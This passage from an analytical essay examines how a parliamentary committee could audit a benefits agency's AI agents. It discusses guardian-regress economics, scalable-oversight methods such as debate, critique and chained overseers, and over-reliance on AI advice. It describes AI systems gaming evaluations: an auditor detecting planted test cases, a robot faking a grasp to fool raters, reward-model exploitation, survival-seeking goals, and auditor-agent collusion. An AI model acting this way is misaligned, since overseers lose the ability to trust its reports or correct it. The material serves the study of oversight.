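The 300 missing letters should not count in the agency's favour, or the agency could improve its results by losing documents. Zhao would have auditors report a lost log as a separate failure of record-keeping, and in Kainan and Hershman's design for software changes, a missing record does not pass. The 148,900 figure is also uncertain. If the auditing AI catches 80% to 90% of bad letters and staff have confirmed 800, then it has passed roughly another 90 to 200. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want audit reports to include the auditor's false alarm rate and limits of detection, where measurements exist. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for auditing the leading AI companies, suggests standard levels of assurance so that readers know which conclusions a given audit can support.

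The cryptographic signature on a verdict lets anyone confirm who issued it and that nobody has changed it since. Such signatures are well established in software distribution. But as Kainan and Hershman explain, a valid signature does not show that a statement is true or that it includes every relevant fact. A signed verdict therefore protects the committee from a forged or edited audit, but not from a bad one.

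### Passing serious findings to people

Bakker would send serious violations to officials, regulators or the public. For the benefits agency, the findings should go directly to the committee, because the agency could delay or soften them if it saw them first. The fifty wrongful refusals are easy to miss one at a time, so the auditing AI could also group the findings. Forty of the refusals shown together, with their shared circumstances marked, would be much harder to overlook. The staff would then open the files, compare them with the outside records and question the agency.

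The claimants also need to be told. *When Agents Act Unwatched* observes that an operator can hold a complete technical trace while the affected person has no notice, no identifier for the action and no way to get it corrected. The 800 people who received letters they could not answer should therefore get new ones, with a proper reason, a case number and a fresh deadline for appeal. They need their own records, not the whole log, which would expose other claimants' health and finances. The counts and the text of the test would usually be enough for the public.

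Almeida, Filgueiras and Mendonça (2026), in *Governing AI Agents with Democratic ‘Algorithmic Institutions’*, have doubts about this whole approach. They accept that manual checks and periodic reviews cannot keep pace with AI agents, but they insist that people lead the auditing, and they warn against adding layers of algorithmic controllers that end up excluding humans. The benefits audit partly meets their demand, since parliament defines the test, staff judge the flagged files and the committee decides what to ask for, although whether the committee can get a response is a separate matter. However, unless the staff also drew files at random or planted violations of their own, no person would look at the 142,000 or so refusals that the auditing AI had not flagged.

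## Does adding an auditor only move the problem up one level?

The committee accepts the unopened refusals only because it trusts the auditing AI. An old argument holds that the committee gains nothing this way, since it might as well have trusted the agency. The argument has three premises:

1. The overseer cannot check the institution itself, so it gives the checking to somebody or something else.
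2. Whoever checks on another's behalf is a delegate.
3. No delegate deserves trust unless somebody checks it.

If all three hold, every checker needs another checker, so the chain either never ends or ends with a checker whom nobody checks.

### From Juvenal to Hurwicz

The argument's slogan, "who will guard the guards themselves?", comes from the Roman satirist Juvenal, in a passage about husbands who keep their wives under guard. Plato's *Republic*, written about five hundred years earlier, was more optimistic. In it, Socrates says that the guardians of a city must not get drunk, and Glaucon agrees that it would be absurd for a guardian to need a guard. The economist Hurwicz (2007) compared the two passages in *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, a Nobel lecture on what it takes to enforce a rule. Hurwicz argued that enforcement succeeds when people find breaking the rules less attractive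 than keeping them. The comparison has to cover every action open to them, including illegal ones. A guard can take a bribe or sleep through the shift, so a scheme that considers only what guards are supposed to do does not answer Juvenal's question.

Hurwicz took the regress seriously, noting that "an infinity of guardians is not usually available". But people do enforce many rules fairly well, so the regress argument must contain a mistake, and his lecture describes several ways the chain of guardians can end.

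Some enforcement needs no guardian, such as a device that slashes the tyres of anyone who leaves a car park by the wrong exit. In other cases the third premise fails, because some people behave well without a guard. Hurwicz used the term "intervenors" for people whose ethics rule out corruption and who have enough power or standing to discourage it in others. They may be rare, but societies that work well try to choose their judges from among them.

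The chain can also end with voters. Suppose the police and their supervisors are corrupt, but the supervisors are elected. Voters can vote them out, which gives the next supervisors a selfish reason to keep the police honest. The second premise does not apply to voters, who check on their own behalf. Ambition may be enough even without elections or unusual virtue. In one of Hurwicz's examples, members of an agency took bribes and passed a share up to their supervisors, until higher judicial officials set up a sting operation. The officials were not elected, but the arrests helped their careers and protected them from blame.

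These answers refute the claim that enforcement is impossible, but they are less reassuring for the committee, because voters can only punish failures they have heard about. Hurwicz also describes a circle in which guard 1 watches the treasure, guard 2 watches guard 1, guard 3 watches guard 2, and guard 1 watches guard 3. The circle needs no fourth guard, but it works only if being watched makes a guard truthful. The three guards could divide the treasure among themselves without changing who watches whom.

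### When the supervisor sides with the delegate

*Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985), the working paper for an influential 1986 article, analyses what happens when a supervisor cooperates with the delegate it is meant to watch. In the model, a delegate (in the benefits case, the agency) does the work, a supervisor (the auditing AI) learns something about how well the delegate did it, and a principal (the committee) relies on the supervisor's report.

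In the paper's simplest example, a worker makes parts, some of them faulty. The owner sees only that the parts arrive. A production engineer tests a sample and reports the number of faults. If no hidden payments pass between engineer and worker, the owner can simply pay the engineer a flat salary, which gives the engineer no reason to lie, and cut the worker's pay for each reported fault. The owner is then as well informed as if she had tested the sample herself.

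This fails if the worker can secretly pay the engineer. Suppose each reported fault costs the worker €10 and the engineer finds eight. An honest report would cost the worker €80, so if he gives the engineer €40 to report none, both are €40 better off. The owner could try to outbid him by paying the engineer a bonus for each reported fault. If the bonus is below €10, the two still gain by hiding faults and sharing what they save. If it is above €10, more faults earn them more money together, so the worker has a reason to make some on purpose. At exactly €10, their joint income doesn't depend on quality, so the worker has no reason to take care. Tirole concludes that the supervisor in this extreme case is "completely useless", and that the owner would not hire one.

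The result depends on the owner having no other evidence about quality. If customers returned bad parts, she could tie the engineer's pay to the returns, and Tirole notes that a supervisor might then be worth hiring. Successful appeals could give the committee similar evidence. Each time a claimant overturns a refusal that the auditing AI had approved, the committee learns that the AI missed an error, without having to ask it.

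An auditing AI has no use for €40, but even between people, hidden transfers are seldom cash. Tirole cites the sociologist Michel Crozier's studies of two French state organisations, where foremen usually sided with their workers and their superiors struggled to get information about the shops. Long relationships make such alliances easier, which may be one reason organisations use outside consultants and move officials around. Even if the auditing AI has no interests, the company that supplies it does. If the company hopes to sell the agency something next year, that prospect can influence the audit as a bribe would, without anyone mentioning it.

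Later economists have extended the model. In *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, Bac and Kucuksenel (2006) add a deal made in advance, in which the delegate pays the supervisor not to look. This type of collusion may be more worrying for an audit, since a supervisor who has not looked has no findings to suppress. In *Making Corruption Harder*, Ortner and Chassang (2018) study a possible remedy, in which the principal varies the monitor's incentives at random so that the person offering a bribe does not know how large it must be. They show that this can work, but whether it does depends on what the parties already know, which the principal cannot observe.

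### Rahman's till

A supervisor can fail without any bribe, just by not checking. *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman 2012) proposes a contract for this case. The draft (Rahman 2010) opens with Ann, a restaurant owner who is too busy to count the money in the till herself, so she hires Bob to check every night whether it matches the bills.

The obvious ways of paying Bob all fail. On a flat wage, he can skip the counting and report whatever he likes. If he gets a bonus for finding a mismatch, he will report one every night, and if the bonus is for a clean till, he will never report one.

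Rahman's solution is for Ann to secretly take some money out of the till now and then. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he reports none, so he has to count the money to be sure of his wage.

A little algebra shows how strong the incentive is. Let w be Bob's wage, c the amount of money that would just compensate him for the effort of counting, and q the share of nights on which Ann takes money, which we assume is below one half. Bob has two sensible options:

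- Count, and earn w − c.
- Skip the counting, always report a clean till, and earn (1 − q)w on average.

Bob will count if w − c is greater than (1 − q)w, which simplifies to qw > c. If the wage is €60 and Ann takes money one night in ten, he counts as long as he values the effort of counting at less than €6. If she takes money one night in a hundred, the threshold falls to 60 cents, and the owner would have to pay Bob €600 a night to raise it back to €6. Rahman's formal model uses separate payments for the two kinds of correct report, so the owner can save the large one for the rare nights when Ann takes money, but that payment still has to grow as the tests become rarer.

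Ann never counts the till, but she knows the right answer on test nights because she arranged it. The contract stops the regress this way, since no second monitor has to redo Bob's work. Rahman calls the secret test a "trick question" and finds it in ordinary use. American airport security superimposes images of bombs on its inspectors' screens, and government investigators have smuggled nuclear materials across the US border to test the patrols.

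Rahman argues that nobody needs to worry if Bob finds a shortcut that Ann's tests cannot detect. If the shortcut gives the same pattern of reports as proper counting, whatever anyone does to the till, then it catches thieves as well as counting does. This is a clever way out of the regress, but it works only if the reports match in every case. A shortcut that matches proper counting only on the thefts Ann has thought of trying may fail on another kind.

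For the contract to work, Ann must keep her side of it, even though she could save the wage on any given night by lying about whether she took money. Bob must have no way to learn what she did except by counting. The violations that matter must leave a trace that monitoring can detect at least occasionally. The payments must be large enough to make up for how rarely the tests happen. Finally, the people involved must not collude. In the formal model, the owner tests the monitor by secretly telling a worker to shirk, and the worker could simply tell the monitor, which Rahman calls a notable weakness. Adjusting the payments can remove the worker's reason to volunteer the secret, but with one worker and one monitor it cannot stop the monitor from buying it.

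The simple version of the deal can also discourage Bob from reporting real thefts. Suppose a waiter steals on a night when Ann has taken nothing. Bob counts, reports the mismatch honestly, and loses his wage. If waiters take money more often than Ann does, a mismatch is probably their work, and Bob does better to keep quiet. Ann can fix this by recounting the till whenever Bob reports a mismatch she did not cause, and paying him if he was right. Likewise, if engineers score an auditing AI on planted cases and treat every other flag as a false alarm, they will train it to ignore real violations. They need someone to investigate those flags before scoring them.

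### An auditor that earns no wage

Part of Rahman's contract applies directly to the supplier of the auditing AI, because the supplier does earn money. A supplier can save on computing costs by having the system skim long files, much as Bob saves effort by not counting. The committee can plant wrongful refusals among the real refusals and make part of the supplier's fee depend on the system reporting them.

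The committee has to control the AI system itself by some means other than pay. It can test several systems on planted cases and choose the best, replace a system that starts to fail, or have engineers retrain it on the cases it missed. Selection and replacement work even if nobody knows why a system behaves as it does. They also require less testing than with people, because a test of one copy of an AI system is good evidence about every other copy of the same version run under the same conditions, while a test of Bob reveals nothing about the next bookkeeper's honesty. When the supplier issues an update, the committee has to test again.

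Retraining is a weaker substitute. Bob wants money before Ann hires him, and wants it just as much on nights when she has set no test. He cannot tell which nights those are, so he does the count every night. Training instead alters a system until it scores well, and different habits can produce the same score. *Automating Supervision of AI Delegates*, a book chapter by Tallinn and Ngo from the early 2020s, gives the example of an AI system that learns to follow instructions in a virtual world full of traps. It learns to avoid the traps, since a trapped system cannot finish its task. Its score is the same whether it avoids them for the sake of the task or because it now pursues its own survival as a goal, and its behavior would differ only if somebody told it to walk into a trap.

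An auditing AI could go wrong in a similar way. Suppose the committee's staff invent the planted claimants, and the invented paperwork is slightly tidier than real paperwork. If engineers reward the AI for reporting planted cases, it may learn to detect tidy paperwork. It would then pass every test but find none of the fifty wrongful refusals. Bob can't pass his tests this way, because the money Ann takes leaves the same gap in the till as the money a waiter takes. Broader and more realistic tests reduce the problem, and Tallinn and Ngo recommend widening the training data for this reason.

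Training also depends on somebody judging the results correctly. Tallinn and Ngo describe an experiment in which people rewarded a simulated robot for grasping a ball. The robot learned to hold its claw between the ball and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp the ball. Staff who reward an auditing AI for findings that look well argued may similarly get more convincing arguments without getting better findings. They can penalise every trick they notice, but the system still has an incentive to use tricks they miss.

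People are still needed when the judge is automated. Developers often train a second system, a reward model, to imitate human ratings so that people don't have to rate everything. In one set of experiments, after people stopped providing new ratings, the systems in training eventually found behaviour that the reward model scored highly but nobody wanted. A committee that wrote its planted cases once and reused them for years should expect a similar result.

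### Whether the auditor is easier to check than the agency

Some delegates are easier to check than others. Ann can check Bob by remembering what she took, which is much less work than counting the till every night. The regress argument assumes that all delegates are equally hard to check, in which case replacing trust in the agency with trust in an auditor would achieve nothing. Whether the argument succeeds therefore depends on whether an auditing AI is easier to check than the institution it audits.

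An auditing AI is probably easier to check than the agents it audits. The agency's AI agents gather evidence, write to claimants, apply dozens of rules and pay out money. The auditing AI only has to read files and flag some of them, and it needs no power to pay or refuse anyone. Because its task is narrower, the committee may be able to use an older, less capable system whose faults people already know. The committee can also watch it far more closely than it could watch an official. Engineers can record everything the system does and ask it the same question a thousand times with one detail changed, which few people would accept in a job. They can run these tests every night without delaying claims. People and AI systems also tend to fail in different ways, so a trick that fools the auditing AI may not fool the staff member who opens the file.

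The amount of checking needed also depends on how much the auditor decides for itself. Tallinn and Ngo distinguish AI tools that help a person supervise from "recursive supervision", in which one AI delegate supervises another, which might supervise a third. If the staff choose the question and the software searches a million files for the answer, the software is close to being a tool. If the software also decides what to ask, the committee has taken on a second delegate, whose choice of questions needs checking too.

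The auditor also doesn't have to be perfect to be useful. If it catches 80% of the fifty wrongful refusals, ten remain. A second auditor that caught 80% of those ten would leave two. There could always be another auditor to add, but fewer wrongful refusals stay hidden at each step. This assumes that the second auditor is good at catching the cases the first missed. If it misses the same ten, it adds expense without uncovering any more wrongful refusals.

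The case against relying on an auditing AI is that the committee gets regular evidence of its false alarms but almost none of its misses, which the committee most needs to know about. Staff open the file when the auditor flags a decision, so they find out if the flag was a mistake, but nothing prompts them to check a wrongful refusal that it passes. The committee may trust the auditor more each year because every flag has been well founded, while the same kind of violation keeps going unreported. Planted cases measure misses, but only for the kinds of violation that somebody thought to plant.

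An auditing AI that is simple enough to check easily may be worse at its job. Tallinn and Ngo observe that the more sophisticated an AI system is, the harder it is to tell whether it is behaving as intended, and that even experts at chess and Go struggle to tell a machine's blunders from its brilliant moves. A simple auditor might have the same difficulty with a capable agency system. The committee could replace it with a more capable one, but the new auditor would be harder to check and would need an auditor of its own.

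Neither side is right about every audit, because an auditor can be easy to check on one promise and hard to check on another. One rule says that every refusal letter must go out in time for an appeal. Auditing this only requires comparing two dates, and a clerk can confirm in an afternoon that the software does it correctly, so no second auditor is needed. Another rule says that a claimant must be able to answer the reason for a refusal. Checking the auditor on this rule takes more work, but staff can use parliament's rulings on sample letters as a guide. They can write new letters, rule on them in the same way, and check whether the auditing AI gives the same rulings. This is far less work than reading 150,000 refusals, so the auditor is still much easier to check than the agency.

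The fifty wrongful refusals are harder to test for, because an odd combination of circumstances produces them. To find out whether the auditing AI would report them, the committee would have to plant refusals with the same combination, which it cannot do until somebody has noticed the combination. By then, the committee could search the files for those cases itself. For faults that nobody has imagined, checking the auditor is about as hard as checking the agency, and the first useful evidence may well come from a claimant who appeals and wins.

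## Can a weaker evaluator supervise a more capable system?

An auditing AI simple enough for the committee to check will often be less capable than the agents it audits. AI researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for methods that let a weaker evaluator, human or machine, supervise a more capable AI system. Most of their work concerns AI companies, which expect to build systems with more knowledge than their makers have, but the committee faces the same problem on a smaller scale.

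### Why judging can be easier than doing

Finding two whole numbers above one that multiply to 8,051 takes a while by hand, but anyone can check in seconds that 83 × 97 works. Office work is often similar. A caseworker may have to read thirty documents and apply a dozen rules to decide a claim. If somebody points out that the decision counts one savings account twice, a clerk can compare the two entries in a minute without knowing how to decide claims.

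AI models also tend to be better at judging answers than at producing them. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) gave models programming problems and logic puzzles. The stronger models solved 60% to 74% of them, but correctly judged whether a proposed answer was right 76% to 91% of the time. Some of that accuracy requires no skill at judging, because if a model solves 70% of the problems, a checker that approves all its answers is right 70% of the time.

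The advantage also depends on what the judge has to establish. A judge needs only one counterexample to show that an answer is wrong, but has to rule out every possible fault to show that it has none. Confirming that nothing is wrong with a claims file can take as long as deciding the claim again. A weak judge therefore does much better if somebody points out where the faults might be.

### Debate, critique and recursive supervision

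In 2018 Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed to get that help from a second AI system. In their method, debate, two systems argue for opposite answers and a human judge picks the winner. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the central idea as the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If one system defends a wrong refusal, the other can point to the double-counted account, and the judge has to check only that. The 2018 paper tested debate on image recognition, where the debaters revealed information to help a limited judge classify a picture. It left open whether people would understand debates on harder subjects.

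Critique is simpler, because one system answers and another looks for faults. Elasky and colleagues cite earlier work in which AI-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and computer code, though the critics sometimes reported faults that did not exist. The same line of work found that larger models write answers that are harder to criticise but are also better critics. Critique can therefore still work as the capability gap grows, provided the overseer can use a critic about as capable as the system that wrote the answer.

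Two other proposals from 2018 used recursion. In iterated amplification, proposed by Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, a person splits a hard question into easier ones, gives those to copies of an AI system and combines the answers. Engineers train a better system on the results, and that system then helps with harder questions. In recursive reward modelling, proposed by Leike and colleagues, AI systems help people evaluate a task in parts when they could not evaluate it as a whole.

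These methods have known weaknesses. A debater can make an argument that is persuasive but too convoluted for the judge to assess, and theorists have since designed stricter rules of debate to discourage this. Recursion requires questions that can be split into parts and answered separately. If the auditing AI split each refusal into questions about savings, address and household, it might find no error in any part and still miss the fifty wrongful refusals, because the error is in how the parts combine.

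### How long should a chain of overseers be?

In April 2025 Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, put numbers on recursive supervision. They treated oversight as a game between an overseer and a system that is trying to get past it, and gave each player a skill rating like those of chess players. The overseer's probability of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

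where E_G is the overseer's rating and E_H is the rating of the system it oversees. Equal ratings give 50%. If the overseen system is 400 points ahead, the odds are ten to one against the overseer, so it wins one game in eleven, or 9.1%.

The model treats skill at a particular game as separate from general ability, and relates the two with a line that is flat, then rises, then goes flat again. Below some level of ability a player can't play at all, and above a higher level more ability doesn't help. Two superhuman players of noughts and crosses, for example, always draw. Some parts of a benefits audit, such as comparing the date on a letter with the deadline for appeal, are on the upper flat stretch, so being cleverer gives the agency's AI agents no advantage as long as they can't alter the dates.

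On the rising stretch, a chain of overseers may help. People use an overseer they trust to check a somewhat more capable system. If that system passes, it becomes the trusted overseer of a still more capable one, and so on up to the system they want to supervise. The chain succeeds only if every step does, so its chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. Adding a level narrows the gap at each step, which makes each step more likely to succeed, but it also adds another step that can fail.

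Suppose the first overseer and the final system are 400 points apart in general ability, and each extra point of general ability adds one point of skill on both sides. Suppose also that an overseer and an overseen system of equal ability are evenly matched. Oversight in one step across the whole gap then succeeds 9.1% of the time. With an intermediate system halfway up, each step spans 200 points and succeeds 24.0% of the time, but both steps succeed only 0.24 × 0.24 = 5.8% of the time, which is worse than using a single step. Adding more levels would not help, because even a step between equals fails half the time.

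Now suppose that the task favours the overseer by 400 points, so that it would beat an equally capable opponent ten times in eleven. A single step across the 400-point capability gap cancels that advantage, and the overseer wins 50% of the time. With two steps, each overseer is 200 points ahead and wins 76.0% of the time, so the whole chain succeeds 57.7% of the time. With four steps, each overseer is 300 points ahead and wins 84.9% of the time, but the chain succeeds only 52.0% of the time. Even the smallest step can't succeed more than ten times in eleven, so a long enough chain will probably fail at some step.

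The same formula gives the other figures in this table, all for a gap of 400 points:

| Overseer's built-in advantage | One step | Two steps | Four steps | Ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.1% | 5.8% | 1.7% | under 0.1% |
| 400 points | 50.0% | 57.7% | 52.0% | 30.6% |
| 800 points | 90.9% | 94.0% | 93.2% | 88.2% |

Extra levels of oversight help only when each step favours the overseer, and only up to a point. They also help less than increasing the overseer's advantage. Going from no advantage to 400 points raises the one-step figure by about 41 percentage points, while the best chain length then adds fewer than eight. A committee should probably try to increase the auditor's advantage before it buys another layer of AI.

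A chain of evaluators is more vulnerable to a single failure than two auditors who read the same files. The committee trusts the second system only because the first approved it, so a failure early in the chain can make every later approval unreliable.

Engels and colleagues estimated how often oversight would succeed in four games, using the best number of steps for each. At a general capability gap of 400 points, the rates were 51.7% in debate, 13.5% in Mafia (a party game of hidden roles), 10.0% in a game of finding a hidden fault in a program, and 9.4% in a simulated contest at a fictional AI company. The rates were lower still for stronger systems. Even the debate rate is poor, because a judge who tossed a coin would score 50%, whereas a random player in the other games almost never wins.

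These percentages should not be read as forecasts. The experiments ran from February to April 2025, and the strongest model was a version of GPT-4o, which is now several generations old. The models' general ratings spanned only 274 points, so the figures for a 400-point gap extrapolate beyond the data. Those ratings came from Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the answers they prefer, and such votes measure ability imperfectly. The calculation also treats the steps as independent, so it would overstate the chance of successful oversight if a fault in one system tended to recur in the next.

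In debate, more capable models were better judges but no better at winning as debaters. In the game about hidden faults, ability helped the overseen side more than the overseer. Engels and colleagues conclude that a good oversight task should give the overseer an initial advantage and reward the overseer's ability more than its opponent's. People who design an audit have some influence over both the initial advantage and how much each side's ability matters.

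The paper also considers what happens when an institution has to repeat the exercise, for example each time it adopts a more capable system. If every round has a 5% chance of failure and any failure is permanent, the chance of still being in control drops below half after fourteen rounds. Mistakes in a benefits audit are usually easier to correct, because next year's audit can catch what this year's missed. But if a compromised auditor helps choose its successor, the failure may well last.

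### Debate as a source of training labels

Whether debate helps in practice depends partly on what the judge can see. Elasky and colleagues summarise earlier experiments in which judges answered questions about a passage they could not read. Debate helped these judges because the debaters brought out evidence from the passage. When judges could see everything, the gains shrank or disappeared.

Their own experiments, published in May 2026, tested the harder case, in which the judge sees the whole problem and the proposed answer. The aim was to produce training labels, the verdicts developers use to reward a model for correct answers.

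In each trial, a strong model proposed an answer and argued for it. The same model, acting as a critic, stated whether it agreed and why. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was correct. For comparison, the judge also evaluated answers with only the proposer's argument. The tests used five pairings of a strong model with a weaker judge, on 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles with known answers.

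Adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points in three of the five pairings and made no measurable difference in the other two. The score weighs right and wrong answers equally, so a judge can't score well by approving everything. Most of the gain came from the judge rejecting wrong answers it had accepted without the critic.

Elasky and colleagues explain the split by two conditions. The critic has to be better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge has to check the critic's claims. Both conditions failed in the two unsuccessful pairings. When there was no critic, one judge did its own verification in 67% to 82% of the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed, but this fell to 16% to 31% when there was one. It summarised what each side had said instead of testing the critic's objection. Five pairings are too few to establish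 a rule, and the three successful pairings were also the most capable, so general ability may explain some of the result.

The critic's first statement produced all of the gain, and later rebuttals left the verdict unchanged in 94% to 99% of cases. On the programming problems, replacing the critic with a second independent adviser did not close the gap. These results suggest a fairly simple arrangement for the committee, in which one system reviews a refusal, another criticises the review once, and a judge checks the criticism. The committee could use planted cases beforehand to test whether the critic is better than the judge and whether the judge really checks the criticism.

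### When the experts settle it between themselves

In July 2026, Jiang and colleagues compared debate with a non-competitive alternative they call disagreement resolution. They collected 620 difficult multiple-choice questions on which two strong models disagreed and one of them was right. In debate, each model had to defend its original answer for up to five turns. In disagreement resolution, the models looked for the exact point on which they differed and could change their answers. A much weaker model then gave the final answer.

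The weak judges were right 62.1% of the time after joint resolution and 49.2% after debate. One of the two experts was always right at the start, so choosing between them at random would have scored 50%, and debate did no better than chance. Judges who read separate advice from both experts, with no exchange between them, were right 57.0% of the time. Joint resolution helped the weakest judges most, and somewhat stronger judges did better with debate.

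But it is doubtful that the judge in joint resolution is still evaluating the answers. The experts agreed in at least 96% of cases, and the judge accepted their agreed answer more than 99% of the time. The better expert in each pair, answering alone, averaged 64.6% accuracy, slightly more than the procedure achieved. The judge did not know which expert was better, so the procedure was still useful to it. However, its accuracy depended almost entirely on the experts, and when they agreed on a wrong answer, it nearly always accepted it.

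Jiang and colleagues state that they assume the experts are honest. That may be reasonable for two models working on a chemistry question, but it is less justified in an audit, where the committee is partly trying to find out whether the agency's account is honest. If the agency's AI agents and the auditing AI settled their disagreements in private and sent the committee a joint answer, the two systems would in effect make the decision, even though the committee kept the formal authority. The committee would do better to ask for the point of disagreement, the evidence on each side and a record of which system changed its position.

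### Judging safety proposals

Much of the work that people want AI to judge has no answer that a researcher can look up, unlike programming problems and multiple-choice questions. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested whether AI models could judge proposals for AI safety research, using the preference of experienced researchers as the right answer.

Ten researchers scored 135 proposals written by a model. Each proposal went to four of them, who scored it alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final benchmark contains 92 pairs of proposals, chosen because a researcher was confident after discussion that one was clearly better. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, picked the same proposal as the researchers in 60% of pairs, against an estimated 77% for other researchers. Most models did about as well as chance.

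Irrelevant details also affected the models' answers. When the experimenters swapped the order of two proposals, some models changed their stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. An audit office could check its own system the same way, by showing it a pair of letters in both orders.

General ability did not predict the results well. Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents, but they scored near chance here. With only 92 pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way, so small differences between models mean little.

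The comparison with people is not quite even, because the researchers who provided the labels could talk to a colleague before settling their scores, while the models worked alone. One commenter on *TASTE* at the forum LessWrong doubted that either side had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The estimate for humans is also rough, because it often compares scores from different people. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

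AI models may do better when an experiment can settle the question. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Wen and colleagues in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would perform better on benchmarks, and in some cases outperformed human experts. Two tests of judgement about AI research are weak evidence for a general rule. But an auditing AI might show the same pattern, since a model can learn more easily from measured outcomes than from conflicting opinions.

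### What carries over to a public audit

In some respects a public audit is easier than these tests. The overseen side in Engels and colleagues' games was trying to win, whereas most wrongful refusals are ordinary mistakes that nobody is hiding. Parliament can also make the auditor's task easier by law. It can give the auditing AI the treasury's payment records, require the agency to state each reason in a set form, and allow the auditor far more time on a file than the agency spent. None of the experiments measured how many rating points such powers would add, but this kind of advantage matters most in the worked cases.

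A committee with twenty staff and a million files cannot read everything, so it is also closer to the judge who cannot read the passage than to the one who sees everything. Jiang and colleagues regard hidden evidence as an artificial barrier because it does not reproduce a real difference in ability, but the committee does face this barrier. Two systems that had to quote the documents for and against a refusal could save the staff a lot of reading, as long as the staff could open the file and check the quotations. However, the judges in the 2026 experiments were AI models, and people may use such help better or worse than they did.

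More capacity for oversight does not guarantee more oversight. Chan and colleagues, writing about AI companies that automate their own research, define the oversight gap as the difference between the oversight an activity needs and the oversight it gets. AI can narrow the gap by producing detailed logs and better monitoring tools. It can also widen the gap by producing more work to review while fewer people know the work well enough to spot errors. An organisation may also leave its capacity for oversight unused because of cost or neglect. If AI made each decision so cheap that the benefits agency began to reassess every claimant monthly, the agency would make twelve million decisions a year, and an auditing AI that had kept up with one million would fall behind.

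The greatest difficulty in applying these results to audits is that many audit questions have no established correct answer. Two AI systems could debate whether a claimant can respond to the letter telling her that her claim resembles others that later proved inaccurate, and neither would have to lie. One might stress that the letter gives her nothing to dispute, and the other that a fuller letter would help fraudsters. The theory behind debate predicts that the truth has an advantage over a lie, but it gives no reason to think that the claimant's interest has an advantage over the taxpayer's, or the reverse. The more persuasive system might therefore win.

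Debate could still clear up the facts in such a dispute. For example, one side may be wrong about whether fuller letters led to more fraud when another agency tried them. A judge could use the systems to settle questions like that and leave people with a mandate to weigh the interests involved. But the two tasks can't always be fully separated, because somebody has to decide which facts are relevant, and an auditing AI that decides this influences the outcome before any politician sees the dispute.

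Parliament's rulings on sample letters can provide some of the missing correct answers against which to test the auditing AI. Baig and colleagues used researchers' preferences in a similar way, but parliament's rulings have a democratic basis that agreement with experts would lack. If a later parliament rules differently, that does not necessarily mean the auditor was wrong.

Staff who assemble such a test would need to be careful about which letters they leave out. The researchers in *TASTE* agreed with each other only 53% of the time before discussion, hardly more than chance. Baig and colleagues reached 77% by adding the discussions, keeping only confident judgements and requiring a clear difference in score. That is sensible for a benchmark, which needs reliable labels. In a public audit, though, low agreement can be a sign that citizens want different things. The resemblance letter would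 probably be among the first cases dropped, and a test without such cases will make the auditing AI look more dependable than it is.

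## Do people with AI help still judge for themselves?

In every arrangement described so far, a person makes the final decision. The auditing AI flags a refusal, a second system may criticise the flag, and then one of the committee's twenty staff decides whether the agency did wrong. If the staff approve whatever the auditing AI flags, the committee is not judging for itself, and Parliament could replace every member without changing the committee's findings.

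People over-rely on an AI tool when they accept its wrong answer but would have judged correctly without it. Agreeing with the tool is not a fault in itself, since a person who agrees with a good tool will usually be right. Over-reliance is hard to spot in an office because the records look the same whether someone considered a decision before approving it or never read it. Experiments can detect it because researchers know the right answers and can compare people who have AI help with people who do not.

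### Splitting the work by confidence

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested how well people and an AI system check facts together (*Human-AI Complementarity*, 2025). They used 1,918 sentences that Google's chatbot had written for real users and whose accuracy trained raters had already established. The AI fact-checker searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict. 475 people recruited online checked the same sentences without its help.

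The AI was right 87.7% of the time and individual people 75.1%, but using both was more accurate than using the AI alone. The researchers ran the AI fifty times on each sentence and treated the share of usable runs that agreed as its confidence. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of the people who had checked each sentence was right 71.3% of the time. Leaving those 280 to people and the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, or to 91.3% when the people could also see the evidence the AI had found.

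Both gains were statistically significant, but they may be somewhat overstated. The researchers chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences they used to measure the result. The last round was also open to earlier participants, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

This way of dividing the work has a serious gap for an overseer, because no person checks the sentences where the AI is confident. The percentages work out to about 236 sentences that the AI got wrong, including about 125 where it was confident. Even in the best arrangement, these unchecked mistakes made up about three quarters of the remaining errors. The fifty wrongful refusals could easily be mistakes of this kind. If the auditing AI passed them with high confidence, the staff would never open the files.

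### Evidence without a verdict

Jain and colleagues also tested which parts of the AI's output people should see. They showed separate groups of about 72 people different combinations of its search results, quotations, reasoning, verdict and confidence score. On the 280 doubtful sentences, people without help were right 67.3% of the time. The only version that raised that figure significantly, to 73.3%, showed the search results and selected quotations without the AI's reasoning or verdict.

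With the versions of AI help that showed both reasoning and a verdict, people were right on 84% to 86% of the sentences the AI had judged correctly, compared with 71.3% for people without help. On the sentences the AI had misjudged, they did significantly worse than people without help. A verdict shown with a confidence score also caused over-reliance, while a verdict alone had no statistically significant effect of this kind. Evidence alone raised accuracy to 79.3% where the AI was right and did not lower it where the AI was wrong.

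A likely reason is that quotations leave readers to draw their own conclusions. If the AI finds good sources but draws the wrong conclusion from them, a reader who sees only the sources can still draw the right one, but a reader who also sees a fluent argument has less reason to keep looking. People still relied too much on the AI even though the screen warned them that its material could be misleading. In a follow-up test, doubling people's hourly pay if they were accurate enough did not reduce over-reliance either.

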